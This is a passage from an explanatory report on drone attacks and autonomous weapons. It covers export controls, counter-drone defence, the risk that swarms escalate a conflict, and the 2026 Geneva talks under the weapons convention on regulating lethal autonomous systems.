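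Sales controls can take effect before an attack, and they work best on equipment that few companies make. Sales of small drones are hard to control because their motors, radios and processors have many ordinary uses. China's export ban depends on whether the exporter knows, or has reason to know, what the buyer intends. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have still used large numbers of Chinese drones and parts, which suggests that such a ban is hard to enforce when goods pass through a chain of dealers.

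The American restriction has a different purpose. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, was concerned about foreign surveillance and dependence on foreign suppliers. Its decision restricts drones based on where they come from, so a criminal can still buy an American one. Drones already on the market also remain legal to fly.

All these rules need a working authority to enforce them. Rebel-held Idlib had no such authority in January 2018, and a register in Damascus or Moscow would not have protected the bases.

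### Stopping drones in the air

Counter-drone defence is the only one of the four measures that can stop an attacker who has ignored the other three. A defender first has to detect the drones and decide whether they are hostile, and can then interfere with their signals or destroy them with guns, missiles, nets or other drones.

A method suited to an air base can be unacceptable in a city. A drone that loses its position signal or its motors may fall on the people the defender is trying to protect, and so may bullets and missile fragments. At Hmeimim, some of the captured drones exploded. Interference with satellite signals can disturb lawful drones, ships and aircraft nearby. The operator of the Sydney light show blamed a change in the radio environment for its losses.

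Governments restrict the equipment because of these dangers. China's rules forbid unauthorised people even to possess it. The SAFER SKIES Act, an American law of December 2025, responds to the opposite worry, that federal teams cannot be at every stadium. Local police are more likely to be close enough to act, but more users also mean more chances to jam the wrong aircraft, so the training requirement matters.

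In Europe, protection still depends heavily on where an attack takes place, because each member state has its own law on who may disable a drone. The EU has planned a European Drone Defence Initiative to connect national systems, with a first capacity by the end of 2026. Shared detection could give a country more warning of drones crossing its border, but it would help less against drones launched close to the target.

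Physical protection has an advantage because it does not depend on finding a fault in the attacker's drones. A roof over a parked aircraft protects it even if the drone resists jamming. Roofs cannot cover everything, however, and a crowd at an open-air concert needs some other protection.

### Drone swarms and escalation

Drone attacks can also widen a war. In a 2020 article cited by Shi and colleagues, James Johnson argued that AI-controlled swarms could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

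Drones are cheap and carry no crew, so leaders may be more willing to use them than to risk pilots. A large swarm might also find or attack weapons that a country relies on for nuclear deterrence, such as mobile missile launchers, or overwhelm the defences around them. A government that feared losing these weapons could feel pressure to use them first. Because coordinated machines act quickly, its leaders might have little time to find out who had attacked and why.

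The Syrian attack illustrates the problem of attribution. Russia first pointed to an area held by rebels and later to an American aircraft, and the two explanations would call for very different responses. The attack did not lead to a clash between Russia and the United States, but by Russia's account it did no damage, so Russian leaders were under little pressure to retaliate.

The 2025 attack on the Russian airfields is a harder test because it hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded conventionally, which counts against the idea that any successful drone attack on nuclear forces will bring a nuclear reply. The attack is weaker evidence about Johnson's concern with speed, because people piloted the drones, Ukraine quickly claimed responsibility, and Russia kept its missiles and submarines. A swarm that threatened most of a country's nuclear weapons within minutes would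 be a different situation, and there is no evidence from a real case.

Escalation also differs from the other risks of misuse because better defences may not reduce it. If one country can stop most incoming drones, its rival may build more of them or plan to launch them earlier in a crisis. Agreements on which targets are off limits, and a hotline for explaining incidents, address the danger more directly.

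### The case for military use and the case for limits

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons can make war less destructive. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that they had great advantages and could reduce harm under international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war. The delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

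The United States also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes the US working paper from November. The United States preferred a non-binding document because states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed.

Both points have some merit. A weapon that can recognise a radar station may hit fewer houses than an unguided rocket, and unmanned systems keep their own side's soldiers out of danger. But software that finds radar stations accurately may not be able to recognise a soldier who is surrendering or lying wounded. The law protects such soldiers, and their behaviour varies widely.

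The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It warns that police forces might also adopt them, and that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire them.

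The ICRC recommended limiting autonomous weapons' attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but software that still classifies it as a target an hour later would kill civilians. This is a persuasive argument for the restriction, since a tank does not switch between military and civilian use in this way.

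Teams make human control harder. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists swarms among the developments that have increased legal and ethical concern. It contrasts them with older defensive weapons whose operators stay nearby, understand the surroundings and can switch the system off. The search for flaws in swarm software gives a practical reason for this concern. A false position in one drone could send another into an obstacle, and testing each drone alone would not have revealed that flaw.

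### What governments decided in Geneva

Governments had discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, its group of experts agreed on elements for a future document. The treaty's review conference in Geneva endorsed them in November and gave the experts until 2028 to develop the document.

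The conference directed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not agree to negotiate a treaty and left the instrument's legal status open. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to 日本時事新聞, which described the adopted text (CCW/CONF.VII/11), the experts will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

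The two sides had asked for very different things:

| | Document | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision in Geneva | Legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to start negotiations. A majority can pass a resolution in the committee, but a single country can block a decision under the CCW.

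In September, Austria's delegate had warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. The November decision is somewhat better, because the experts now have to write a document instead of collecting elements for one, but a single government can still prevent a binding result in 2028.

Supporters of consensus argue that rules would achieve little without the main military powers, and a protocol does bind only the states that join it. But while governments wait for every power to agree, armies continue to introduce the weapons. An earlier CCW protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them, but armed drones are already in use.

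### Do the rules cover groups of weapons?

Under the agreed elements, one or more weapons and the technical components "operating together" with them count as a single system. Twenty armed drones and the computer that coordinates them could therefore be one system. Such a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it can find, choose and attack a target, and kill people, without its operator stepping in.

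In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Sari pointed out that the wording leaves it unclear which parts belong to such a system. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that merely supplied useful data to a missile battery. In a network of drones, one may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third may attack, and these roles can change from one minute to the next. An unarmed camera drone might then need the legal review that states carry out on new weapons. That would be sensible if its data determine who is killed, but a reviewer would need to know which combinations of drones to examine.

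The 13 drones in Syria would probably fall outside the description. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the time. If somebody gave each drone a destination and a launch time, a person made both choices. The drones with Swarmer's software come closer to fitting the description, because people chose the target but the drones set the timing of each strike.

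The elements contain no separate rules for groups of drones, such as a limit on how many one person may supervise or a test of how they affect one another. Some of the general measures would still restrict a group. Under these measures, states should keep weapons under a responsible human command, limit the scale, duration and area of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.

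Stopping a group is harder than stopping one weapon. If a stop order has an independent 95% chance of reaching each drone, it has only about a 36% chance of reaching every drone in a team of 20 (0.95²⁰). A useful rule for groups would therefore require drones to break off their attack when they lose contact, and the developer to show that the whole team does so under interference.

Even a binding rule of this kind would mainly restrain governments, which can test their weapons and punish officers who misuse them. An armed group with homemade drones is unlikely to follow it. States could make such attacks harder by refusing to supply these groups and by guarding their own stocks, but people at a base or a stadium would still need someone to detect and stop the drones.
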